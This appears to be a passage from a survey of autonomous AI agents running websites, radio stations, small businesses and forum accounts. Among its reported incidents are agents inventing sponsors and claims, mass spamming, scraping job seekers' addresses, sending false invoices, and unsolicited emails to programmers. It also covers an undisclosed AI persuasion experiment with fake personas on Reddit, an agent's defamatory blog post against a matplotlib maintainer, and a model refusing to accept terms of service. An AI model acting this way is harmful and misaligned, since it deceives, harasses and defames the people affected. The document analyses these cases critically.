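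Security is even harder to assess. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined software written largely by AI, nearly all of it for the web. The median time between a project's first and last recorded changes was 8.4 days. The study infers that people probably didn't review or harden most of this code before launch, which is plausible, though a short development period isn't direct evidence of carelessness. Vibe Code Bench doesn't test security. Vals AI hosts some of the generated applications for visitors to try, and asks them not to enter sensitive data or reuse a password.

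Accessibility means that people with disabilities can use the site, for example with a screen reader or only a keyboard. A sighted voter using a mouse would have no reason to notice a missing image description. Agents that test websites might one day check for such problems, but the method in *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (2026) requires people to review each new page before anyone can score an agent's findings on it. That would be a lot of work for a benchmark that generates thousands of pages.

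Voters also can't judge how easy a site is to maintain, because they vote before anyone has had to change it. A site with tangled code can look the same on the first day as one with tidy code, and the client discovers the difference only after asking for several changes.

### The AI Village's websites

The Village's agents had to put their sites on the public internet and find users for them. Tekofsky and AI Digest's machine-written summaries describe four such projects from late 2025.

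| Site | What the agents built | Evidence that people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal websites | Five agents put their own sites online | None reported |
| Poverty-benefits screener | A tool for finding support a household may qualify for | No replies from the 50 or more organisations contacted |
| Daily word game | A version of the puzzle Connections | Some early interest, but no count of players |
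| Museum of the Village's year | 18 exhibits by Claude Opus 4.5 and 8 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None reported |

The personal websites are the clearest evidence that agents could get a site online by themselves. According to AI Digest, five agents did so through the hosting service Netlify during a week in October. Grok 4 spent days struggling with its screen controls, until Claude 3.7 Sonnet built and published a site for it. OpenAI's o3 needed dozens of attempts to fix its own site. A personal site has few functions that can break, so these results mainly show that the sites existed.

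The screener came closer to being useful. The agents thought of it themselves when AI Digest gave them the goal of reducing global poverty, and they built it in about three days. Tekofsky describes the agents' sites as functional. The agents then tried to promote the screener on Reddit, which blocked them, so they emailed charities instead. They spent their last day on a two-space indentation error in a configuration file and had trouble uploading the correction. AI Digest concluded that the project had no real-world impact.

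It's hard to say how much of that was due to the website itself, because even a good tool would have ended up with no users if it was publicized this badly. People looking for benefits have little reason to trust an unknown site, and most of the emails promoting the screener and the word game contained invented claims.

The agents had more trouble getting the word game's site to work. Their goal was to make a popular daily puzzle, but eleven days in, they had spent most of their time on deployment bugs and logins. They had also sent more than 120 promotional emails. A daily game depends on people coming back, and neither account has information on whether anyone did.

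Opus 4.5 made more than twice as many museum exhibits as 3.7 Sonnet, which was released only months earlier. Tekofsky attributes Opus 4.5's faster pace to more reliable and effective actions. This is a real improvement, but the count doesn't measure whether the exhibits were accurate or whether anyone visited them.

In an earlier project, the agents ran merchandise shops that had real customers in the summer of 2025. The agents had misunderstood the printing company's interface, so their T-shirts came in only one size. They discovered this only after the competition had ended, although any customer could have pointed it out.

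Current agents would probably build all of these sites faster and with fewer bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 20.6% on Vibe Code Bench, less than a quarter of Fable 5.2's score. But the sites would not necessarily attract more users, as the Village's second fundraiser showed.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had hundreds of agents running GPT-5.2 work on a much larger project, a web browser, for a week without human help. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that some agents planned the work, some wrote the code and others judged the results, across millions of lines of code.

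Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works". Goldman describes it as buggy, incomplete and not ready for production, and says questions about its security remain open. Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser mainly with AI by 2029, and said he might have been off by three years.

A browser is much harder to build than a website, and keeping hundreds of agents on one project for a week was new at the time. But the project is much weaker as evidence that agents can produce finished work. Millions of lines of code show only that the agents built something, and the browser works only in part, displaying some pages. People already have several free browsers that work properly, so a new one would have to be very reliable to be useful. Jonas Nelle, an engineer on the project, said he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today."

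## Producing and publishing content over weeks and months

The best models already do well on single pieces of writing, as their GDPval results show. Running a publication also requires deciding what is worth publishing, regularly producing pieces that differ from earlier ones, attracting readers or listeners, and eventually bringing in money.

To find out whether an agent can keep a publication interesting, someone has to leave it running for months, and few people have tried.

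### Four radio stations

The fullest evidence comes from internet radio. In December 2025 Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench 2, gave four AI models a station each, with $20 to start and the same instruction: "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit" (*We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened*, 2026). Andon Labs also told the agents that, as far as they knew, they would broadcast forever.

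Each agent ran its station around the clock. It bought songs, chose what to play next, wrote the talk between songs and scheduled programmes. It could also search the web for news, reply to listeners on X, check its audience figures and manage its money. Once the $20 ran out, it had to earn more.

In the first week, Andon Labs thought Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best presenter of the four. It introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with the story of George Harrison writing it in Eric Clapton's garden. Within 96 hours it was short of material and had turned to historical disasters, which it paired with upbeat songs. After describing the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, it played "Timber" by Pitbull and Kesha. The model's reasoning shows that it picked a song about falling trees to match the theme.

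On 17 December, Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and business jargon such as "structural recalibration" began to appear in the broadcasts. The agent first used the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" on 6 January. Four days later it was using the phrase 80 times a day, and by 14 January 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes. By February, roughly 99% of its commentary followed one template, with eight show names that changed with the time of day. Gizmodo also reports that the agent called its listeners "biological processors" and blamed censorship for its small music library, when it had run out of money.

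*Claude* turned to protest and, Barrett Media (2026) reports, spent its budget on protest songs. By Andon Labs' count, it used emphatic capitals, in words such as "RIGHT NOW" and "CONFIRMED", 20 times in the days after a shooting that January and 1,390 times by the middle of February. The two counts may cover periods of different lengths, so the rate may not have risen seventyfold. On 4 March, Claude urged listeners to join organisations working on immigration and prison reform instead of listening to the radio for hours. It declared, "This broadcast is over," but the station was still running that summer.

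Grok kept falling into repetitive loops and claimed to have sponsors that it had made up. According to Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote an overview of AI radio with ChatGPT's help, Grok's output later became so bad that Andon Labs paused the station.

*GPT* was comparatively restrained. There is much less to tell about its station, probably because less went wrong.

Gemini made the only real sponsorship deal of the first six months, when a startup paid $45 for a month of advertising. Barrett Media puts the four stations' combined revenue for that period at a few hundred dollars, so they must have had other income, but its source is unclear.

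### Why the output narrowed

One likely cause is that the agents were working from their own earlier output. An agent's prompt for the next piece of talk probably contains its recent broadcasts, schedule and notes, and the agent is likely to repeat phrases that are already there.

An agent can come to repeat one sign-off even if the model has no preference for it. If the agent sees its last ten sign-offs and each time copies one of them at random, some will drop out by chance, and a sign-off that is no longer among the last ten cannot return. Eventually all ten will be the same. A real model also invents new phrases, which slows this process, but it may favour the phrases it sees most often, which would speed it up.

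The spread of "Stay in the manifest" fits gradual copying fairly well. If the agent used the phrase once on 6 January, its use roughly tripled every day until the 10th and then grew by about 30% a day. A fixed habit of the new model should have appeared at full strength on 17 December, not three weeks later. But the agent may instead have written its format into the schedule, as the eight show names tied to the clock suggest. The same template would then come back every day without gradual copying.

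The agents also got very little feedback. Shimabukuro reports that they had almost no listeners until May 2026. With so few listeners, the agents could learn little from audience figures about whether a programme was good or terrible.

The agents also broadcast without a break, so Gemini filled 96 hours of airtime in four days. A person who presents a three-hour show every weekday needs more than six weeks to fill that much, and the evenings and weekends in between leave time for things to happen that are worth talking about. Claude's broadcasts seem to have become repetitive as well, since in its farewell it promised to finish "without the loops".

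The narrowing of the output is well established, but all of these explanations for it are guesses. All four agents had the same instruction, the same hours and hardly any listeners, yet GPT doesn't seem to have changed as the other three did. These conditions alone therefore can't explain the narrowing, and something about the models must matter too.

Model changes make the cause harder to identify. Gemini's jargon began with the switch to Gemini 3 Flash, which may be more prone to it. But the disasters began before the switch, so the new model can't explain everything. The other stations almost certainly changed models too, because two of them were running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by May, and neither model was out in December. Andon Labs also had only one station per model. A better experiment would run several copies of the same model for a few months, hide the earlier broadcasts from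 half of them, and see whether those copies stayed more varied.

Some stations avoid the problem by giving the AI less to decide. HIPTHER.FM, which opened in July 2026, turns headlines from news feeds into an hourly bulletin for people in gaming, finance and technology, so its material changes whenever the news does. At Radio Tel Aviv, an AI presenter called Odelia hosts two hours every weekday, but a person edits the scripts first. By the station's account, Odelia went six months without missing a show. That is good evidence that AI can produce radio dependably, but it barely tests an agent's judgement, because most of the judgement comes from the news feed or the editor.

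### What changed when people listened

Andon Labs launched the stations publicly on 14 May, and thousands of people tuned in. Its 7 July follow-up, which Shimabukuro summarises, gives listening and revenue figures for each station. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Agent and station | Listening hours | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Thinking Frequencies | 11,200 | $2,662 | $0.24 |
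| Gemini, Backlink Broadcast | 9,700 | $1,948 | $0.20 |
| GPT, OpenAIR | 4,300 | $586 | $0.14 |
| Grok, Grok and Roll Radio | 2,400 | $505 | $0.21 |

These audiences are small. Claude's 11,200 listening hours, spread over roughly seven weeks of continuous broadcasting, average about ten listeners at a time. The stations' total revenue of $5,700 is still far more than they had earned in the previous six months. The main change was the publicity, so most of the increase is probably due to Andon Labs, much as the AI Village's followers accounted for a lot of its agents' success.

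The comparison between stations is more interesting because all four had the same launch. Claude often acknowledged individual listeners and had the largest audience, while GPT engaged with them less and came third. These figures suggest that the agent with the fewest embarrassing failures wasn't the one people most wanted to hear. However, some people may have chosen Claude's station because they had read that it tried to quit, so its larger audience doesn't show that it made the best radio.

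Feedback didn't reliably improve the programmes either. A listener paid Grok one dollar, and Grok treated this as a major sponsorship and mentioned it 131 times. Listeners persuaded Gemini to change languages, and in one episode it broadcast a Nazi marching song before apologising. Agents may keep repeating themselves if they hardly react to their audience, but reacting to everything lets the most persistent listeners control the programme. Human editors face the same problem and have to ignore some feedback.

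The agents weren't much better at deciding what to do with their income. They could write software, buy advertising and email potential sponsors, but they mostly bought more songs and spent very little on finding more listeners.

### A week on Substack

The AI Village's newsletter project was much shorter. The most successful blog, Claude Opus 4.5's, gained 98 subscribers in a week. Tekofsky reports that it had 106 when she reviewed the year, only eight more.

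The blog itself doesn't explain all of that. AI Digest had given the agents other goals by then, and a newsletter doesn't usually grow after its editor has mostly stopped working on it. The agents did use their blogs again to publish predictions about AI progress. Still, the pattern looks like a burst of interest from people who already knew about the Village, not like readers recommending the blog to one another.

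A week is also too short to test whether an agent can keep its content varied. Gemini was a good presenter for most of its first week on the radio. If Andon Labs had ended the experiment after three days, it might have concluded that Gemini could run a station.

### Agents that publish their own logs

Several agents now run small publishing businesses and report on them in public. In *What nobody tells you about running as an AI agent*, an agent called Zac describes trying to earn $100 in about two days. It wrote 127 blog posts, published 58 articles on a site for programmers and put four products on sale, but earned nothing. Even working around the clock for 48 hours, it would have had to write a blog post every 23 minutes, so a lack of content clearly wasn't the problem. Probably no one could have told which posts were worth reading.

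Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* follows an agent called Tally, which had $100, 60 days and a target of $10,000 in revenue. It began by offering a $39 guide to running an agent like itself and a free weekly newsletter about the experiment. On the second day, it found another AI selling similar guides. That AI had been running for about 200 days, and its site still listed $0 in revenue.

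Tally is fairly close to the test that the Village couldn't provide, in which an agent starts a newsletter under an unknown name. Running Unattended's *Week 2* (2026) covers the trial up to 12 October, day 15. The site had 70 visitors in its first week and 61 in its second, and nobody had confirmed a subscription to the newsletter. Tally had earned no revenue and hadn't spent any of the $100.

By then Tally had changed its business. On day 11, it scored 27 ideas on evidence such as whether people were already paying for something similar, and chose to sell visual effects for the game engine Godot. It built two packs of effects in three days, tested them in two versions of Godot and fixed four effects that caused errors. Two strangers opened the checkout for the $6 pack and left without paying. Tally's forecast for the other 45 days, due to end on 26 November, was between $0 and $500.

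The forecast and the change of plan were both sensible, which makes Tally look better at business than the radio agents. But it was still reaching hardly anyone. Its best result so far was seven likes on the social network Bluesky for an animation of its effects, and a week of such clips led to 19 views of the product page.

The newsletter Operation Talon describes an agent with $200 and 90 days that set up a shop, a website and a newsletter, and made its first sale on day nine. Tally had no sales, but this agent's sale could easily have come from a curious reader of the newsletter.

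Each of these accounts is a single self-report, and the agent or its operator stands to gain from attention. A failure can attract readers just as a success can, so it's hard to say which way this biases the accounts. The agents also tend to make content about themselves. Zac writes about being an agent, Tally started out selling a guide to itself, and *Field notes from inside an AI-run company*, published by the agent-run content studio Field Notes Studio, covers the studio's own costs, memory and procedures. These agents have original material only about their own operation, but the market for it is crowded, and much of the audience is building the same thing.

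### Sign-up forms and bank accounts

The agents in these logs could write, publish and build products with little help, but they kept getting stuck when they needed accounts. In Field Notes Studio's *The Signup Wall*, agents wrote a post, reviewed one another's work, put a website online and checked their own bills, then had to wait for a person to fill in the signup form for a service they needed.

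Tally's owner had opened its accounts in advance and given it a prepaid card, because Tally couldn't legally do the banking itself. But an operator can't foresee every account an agent will want. Tally planned to sell its effects on itch.io, a marketplace for games, but the site blocked its automated browser at the sign-up page. Its owner hadn't answered a Slack message since day two.

A missing account can delay even work that doesn't require it. Tally ran all 28 of its scheduled sessions in the second week, but the median session lasted about four minutes instead of the intended 60, usually because Tally decided that the remaining work had to wait for its owner. It later recognised that it could have looked for other ways to reach customers in that time. The next morning, it put the effects on sale on its own site and decided to require a written reason for any future session under 45 minutes.

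Agents face several kinds of obstacles. A bank needs to know which person or company is responsible for an account, and a more capable model won't change that. Blocks on automated browsers are a technical obstacle that varies by site. Talon's operator says the agent set up its shop and newsletter without anyone touching the keyboard. The model can also refuse. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service, even though it was supposed to be running five companies.

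Access to accounts may not be enough for agents to run profitable publications. A few experiments have given agents this access, although the businesses weren't mainly publishers. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent got a bank account, a virtual card, an email address and an iPhone app that was already on sale. It made some useful changes to the app's code but spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

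A larger trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), had worse results. It gave seven agents a computer and $300 each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a discussion site and wrote to them. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Muse paused itself for more than 40 hours in a row.

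The models cost about $2,800 to run, or roughly $130 per agent per day. Andon Labs' radio stations each earned an average of about $30 a day after their launch. The comparison is rough because the models and the work were different, but it suggests that a station with a small audience could have trouble covering the cost of the model that runs it.

The newest test used stronger models and stricter rules. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents weren't allowed to contact strangers or get help from people. Andon Labs reports in *Make Me a Million-Bench* that all 15 businesses lost money and made 12 sales in total.

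| Model | Sales, five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

So opening the accounts in advance doesn't bring in customers. The test shows little else about whether these agents could run a business, because it had no human competitors and lasted only 77 hours. Most companies started by people would also be losing money after that long.

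GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without selling anything, largely because it spent little, including only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that spent nothing and sold nothing would have beaten all three models. A newsletter usually costs money for months before it has enough readers to earn any, so the best strategy on a test this short would be not to publish one.

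## Taking part in discussions with people and other agents

An agent can run a newsletter that nobody answers. A discussion needs other participants, and they have their own opinions about whether the agent belongs there. Posting is the easy part, as Zac's 127 blog posts in two days showed. Taking part also involves four other things:

1. reading what others have written
2. answering it, and coming back when somebody replies
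3. changing one's view, or at least one's behaviour, after a good objection or a bad reception
4. keeping to the rules and customs of the place, including any rules about AI

People often fail at all four too, so an agent's record is most informative when compared with a human one. Researchers can easily count replies from public data, but they can't observe reading and have to infer it from whether a comment fits the post above it.

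### Conversations on Moltbook

The most data comes from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares its posts and comments, from the launch in January to the end of July 2026, with six months of Reddit from 2008. The Reddit period starts when the site first let users create their own communities. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

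| | Moltbook, 2026 | Reddit, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3,251,763 | 1,079,709 |
| Comments | 17,746,686 | 3,124,758 |
| Active accounts | 183,565 | 121,999 |
| Share of accounts that ever commented | 25% | 41% |
| Comments per commenting account | 390 | 62 |

Three-quarters of the agents posted without commenting. The rest commented a great deal, but mostly in one direction. Di Ciocco and colleagues mapped who commented on whom, then looked at every connected group of three accounts. Most patterns were more common on Reddit than among the agents, especially those in which two accounts commented on each other. The notable exception was the pattern in which one account comments on two others and neither comments back.

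A common measure of this is reciprocity, the share of links that go both ways. Suppose agent A comments on B, C and D, and only B comments back. Two of the four links (A to B and B to A) are mutual, so reciprocity is 50%. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found 12.9% among 22,021 agents in data up to 4 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% in data up to 9 March. The difference may come partly from a surge of comments on 5 February, when a few accounts commented on posts across the site.

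Zerhoudi and colleagues cite figures of 22% to 60% for human platforms, but this range is only a rough comparison because the 22% measures people following each other on Twitter, not replies. Still, *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also found unusually little mutual exchange, and it seems safe to say that Moltbook has less of it than human forums.

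Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 60% of posts on Moltbook received no comments. Of the threads with comments, 85.6% had no replies to any comment, and in 91.4% the original author never came back. These figures are probably a little too high, because Moltbook's programming interface doesn't deliver deep threads in full and the researchers collected full threads for only 7,243 busy posts.

Half of the first comments arrived within 55 seconds. A model can read a post and answer it in that time, so the speed doesn't suggest that the post went unread, as it would for a person. The content of the comments is better evidence. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the vocabulary that comments share with the posts they answer, dividing the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two combined. They report 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another. Both figures are low, but short comments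 tend to score low on this measure. A comment with 20 different words, all taken from a post with 150, would score only 13%.

They also used a model trained on human debates to classify how comments relate to posts. It classified 64.6% of cases as having no argumentative connection and only 0.01% as open disagreement. The classifier may miss some of the ways agents respond to each other, but so little disagreement is unusual for a discussion. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a lot of templated and duplicated text but leaves open whether Moltbook is a thin imitation of social life or whether agents have a different kind of social behaviour. The second possibility is hard to rule out, but an agent that never returns to its own thread can't be answering anyone there.

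### Hubs, and one very busy commenter

Activity on Moltbook is concentrated in a few accounts. In the data that Li, Ma and colleagues used, the median agent had five links to other agents and the most connected had 16,879. The agents that wrote the most comments weren't usually the ones that received the most (the correlation between comments written and received was 0.21).

Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no relationship on Moltbook between an agent's activity and its karma, the score meant to reflect its standing. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts. Human forums also have prominent members, but people generally have to take part to become prominent.

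The extreme case is ClawPrint, where Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Tekofsky reports that the site had 37 writers and 3,366 posts, so Opus left about 56 comments per post. The other 36 writers wrote 190 comments, about five each.

Tekofsky doesn't analyse the Opus comments, and some of them may have been thoughtful. But 36 writers who commented five times each can't have kept up a conversation with an agent that commented 187,270 times. A site's comment count is also a poor measure of how lively it is, since someone who saw only ClawPrint's total of 187,460 comments might think it had a thriving community.

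### Do agents learn from votes and replies?

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found hardly any socialisation among AI agents on Moltbook. They define AI socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents, beyond the drift that would have happened anyway. Agents' posts didn't adapt to the community's feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and no agent kept a leading position for long.

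*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reaches a different conclusion. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. They adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Hostile early comments made later comments in the same thread more hostile.

The two studies may be compatible, because upvotes could make an agent post more without changing what it writes. An agent that runs a lot one week will also tend to collect more upvotes and write more posts, even if neither causes the other. But *MoltNet* also found that agents drifted further from their declared personas as they interacted more, so the discussions seem to influence what they write. Nothing suggests that this drift made them better participants, so it isn't quite learning.

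Agents probably learn little from votes on Moltbook, because votes don't train the model behind an agent. A vote can affect later posts only if the scaffold fetches the vote count and the agent keeps some lesson from it in its notes. Even an agent that checked its votes would rarely find any upvotes on its comments, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments had none.

They trace the missing votes to the checklist that agents followed at each visit, which included commenting but not upvoting. Moltbook's advice to upvote good posts and stay on topic had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. Hard limits, such as a cap on how often agents could post, changed behaviour immediately.

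Di Ciocco and colleagues also found that posts on Moltbook kept only loosely to their community's topic. They used a language model to measure how far the posts in each community were from the meaning of its name, with 0 for a perfect match. The average distance was 0.55 on Moltbook and 0.46 on early Reddit. Over the six months, it grew on Moltbook but stayed about the same on Reddit.

Agents respond to one another much more in the AI Village, where they share a chat. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a profile of one Village agent as of December 2026, counts 95 requests that it made to other agents. The other agents agreed to 99% of these and followed through on 88%. Opus 4.7 agreed to 87% of the 74 requests that others made of it. The agents clearly read and answer each other's messages, but agents that agree to nearly every request may not be much use for catching mistakes.

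The profile also describes an agent changing its view. Opus 4.7 had given its own game project a B-minus, then admitted to several more faults after GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which had not worked on the project, reviewed it. Another Claude model wrote this account, and it may contain errors. If it is right, agents can take criticism when something ensures the criticism reaches them.

### Village agents on human forums

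The Village's agents have had little success in discussions among people. Tekofsky reports that Reddit banned OpenAI's o1 in 2025. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 tried to post on the technology forum Hacker News and on LessWrong, but met the objection that its writing didn't look human. When Opus 4.7 tried to promote its game on Hacker News that summer, the site blocked the internet address it was using.

A ban or block mostly reflects a site's policy and is little evidence of whether the agent's writing was worth reading, because few people got to read it. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in charity and global problems, provides slightly better evidence. In April 2026, the account Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) left two comments there about the Village's fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, and readers could vote on them.

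The first comment thanked everyone who had "read, upvoted, or supported this so far" and said that two donors had given $65. The second, four days later, reported a total of $115 from three donors. The comments appear to have scored −8 and −4, which are small enough that a few readers could have decided the result.

Readers may have disliked the comments because they were advertisements and neither replied to anything anyone had said. The second offered a link to a "machine-readable state packet", which is of no obvious interest to a person deciding whether to give. In the agent's favour, it disclosed in its account name that it was a bot, and it posted in a general thread instead of starting new ones.

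### The thank-you emails

At Christmas 2025, Village agents sent emails as "acts of kindness" to people who hadn't joined a discussion with them. According to the Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents took their goal to mean sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers".

In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used the Village's public records to reconstruct how one of these emails was sent. Claude Opus 4.5 wanted to thank Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. It found his email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change he had made on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It entered the address in one session, the subject in the next and six paragraphs of thanks in a third. In a fourth, it pressed "send", saw the sent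 count rise from 58 to 59, and recorded the act of kindness as complete. Two other language designers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, had received their emails within the previous half hour.

The agent was otherwise careful, but it didn't consider whether Pike would want the email. Its final check confirmed only that the message had been sent, which didn't show whether sending it was kind. Pike responded publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He objected to the resources AI consumes, the damage he thinks it does to society, and being thanked by a machine. Van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov, also complained.

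GPT-5.2 sent a similar note to The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers, and added that no reply was needed. This was probably meant to save the staff time, but it also left the agent with no reason to find out how they felt about the note.

According to the Village's summary, the agents responded to the complaints by designing ways to ask for consent first. But AI Digest had also told them to stop, so that instruction may have influenced them more than the complaints did.

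Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, replied to Willison that the emails had wasted very little of people's time, but conceded that AI Digest should probably have acted sooner. He may well be right about the time, since a few hundred emails at half a minute each add up to a few hours. But Pike's complaint wasn't about lost time, and Willison objected that no person had reviewed the emails before they were sent. Willison later made the same objection to the emails to suppliers.

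### The Reddit persuasion experiment

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A person whose view changes can award the commenter a "delta". Participants didn't know about the AI-written comments, which did well in the discussions. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models are long out of date. It also didn't test an autonomous agent, since the researchers checked the comments before posting them.

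The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as people's comments did. For some of the AI comments, a model first guessed the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the reply. This helped very little, if at all, compared with ordinary AI comments.

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Some of the AI accounts also gave false personal histories, including those of a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers argued that telling people would have spoiled the experiment and that the risk of AI persuasion was important enough to justify it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team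 decided not to publish.

The objection about consent also affects how to interpret the result. Readers may have changed their minds partly because they trusted a survivor or a counsellor who didn't exist, so the experiment can't show how persuasive an openly labelled agent would have been. By the four tests, the comments responded to what people had said but broke the forum's rules. The deltas show that other people changed their views, though the AI accounts had no views of their own to change.

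### The matplotlib case

The best-documented quarrel between an agent and a person began on GitHub in February 2026, when an account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to the code of Matplotlib. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in Python. It has about 130 million downloads a month and depends on volunteers. Willison (2026) notes that the proposal responded to a task labelled "Good first issue", which described a possible small gain in speed.

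Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on Shambaugh's blog about what followed, explains that matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to stand behind every new contribution. The task also had a purpose beyond the code. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken to make the change, because the project sets such tasks aside to help new programmers learn. (The maintainers later decided that the gain in speed was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.)

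On 11 February, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the discussion of its proposal. In the post, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice, attributed the refusal to "insecurity, plain and simple", called him a hypocrite by citing his own contributions to the project, and presented invented details as facts. In a second post that day, it listed what it had learned, including "Fight back". The agent later published an apology, but it left the attack online and kept proposing changes to other projects.

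The agent had read a good deal before it wrote, and it answered the refusal but not the reason for it. The attack was still there after the apology, which suggests that the agent had not changed its view.

The post was fairly persuasive. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than to his account or the original discussion. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to withdraw its article because it included quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

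About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator describes the agent as a kind of social experiment to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several companies. The operator had told it to blog often about its work, and mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When it reported a comment on GitHub, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator doesn't explain in the statement why they then left it running for six more days.

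### Was the attack the agent's own conduct?

The claim that it was depends on four premises, and the evidence gets weaker from one to the next.

*A model wrote and posted the text.* Robert Lehmann, a reader, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The Shamblog reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. The posts were long, came close together and had the usual marks of AI writing. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes, and its voice and type of apostrophe differ from those in the posts.

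A person could still have got the text from a chatbot and posted it. As on Moltbook, regular activity is better evidence of a timer than of who had the idea. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent". But a hoaxer would have had to pretend to be an agent for two and a half days before having much reason to expect an audience.

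*Nobody asked for the attack or approved it.* The operator denies doing either and says they didn't read the post before it went up. The agent wrote on GitHub that it received guidance about arguing with maintainers only afterwards. It also apologized and made no further attacks, which would be unexpected if a person had been trying to cause trouble.

However, the operator is anonymous and has good reason to play down their part. They could have sent the agent messages at any point in the 59 hours, and nobody outside has seen any they sent. Their statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", though the context suggests they probably left out a "not". The agent's account is no more reliable, since it said in the same comment that it had deployed itself.

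*The agent's standing instructions didn't call for an angry post about a refusal, but together they came fairly close.* Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary its SOUL.md file was. The file has none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and its one "real rule" includes not being an asshole. But it also calls the agent a "scientific programming God", tells it not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it, and says to push back when necessary. The agent also had an instruction to blog about its dealings on GitHub.

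It isn't clear whether the agent or a person wrote those lines. OpenClaw's template invites agents to edit the file, and the operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech appeared. If the agent added them, the attitude was more its own, although it may have picked something up from its time on Moltbook. Some of the lines contain mistakes, such as "Your a" and "1st ammendment", that look much more like a person's. The file's history could show who wrote them, but nobody has published it.

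There is very little evidence on whether the attack reflects how this agent tends to behave or was one unlucky output. It happened once, and because the operator regularly switched models, outsiders can't tell which one wrote the post. Someone could test this by giving several models the same file, tools and refusal, a hundred times each, and counting the attacks. If one model attacked in 60 runs and the others in none, the model would be the main cause. If they all attacked often, the file would be a likely cause.

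Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. If there was an agent, the chance that it acted without direction rises to about 79% (75/95). These are one person's guesses, but they seem reasonable. The 75% includes both the case where the agent's combative file came from the operator and the case where the agent wrote the file itself, and Shambaugh suspects a mixture. If the two cases were equally likely, the chance that the agent came up with both the attitude and the attack would be under 40%.

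Shambaugh thinks it hardly matters whether an operator ordered the attack, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is true for the person under attack, but the difference matters a lot for judging how agents behave in discussions. If an operator ordered the attack, it shows only that the model will carry out such an order.

### An agent in the comments

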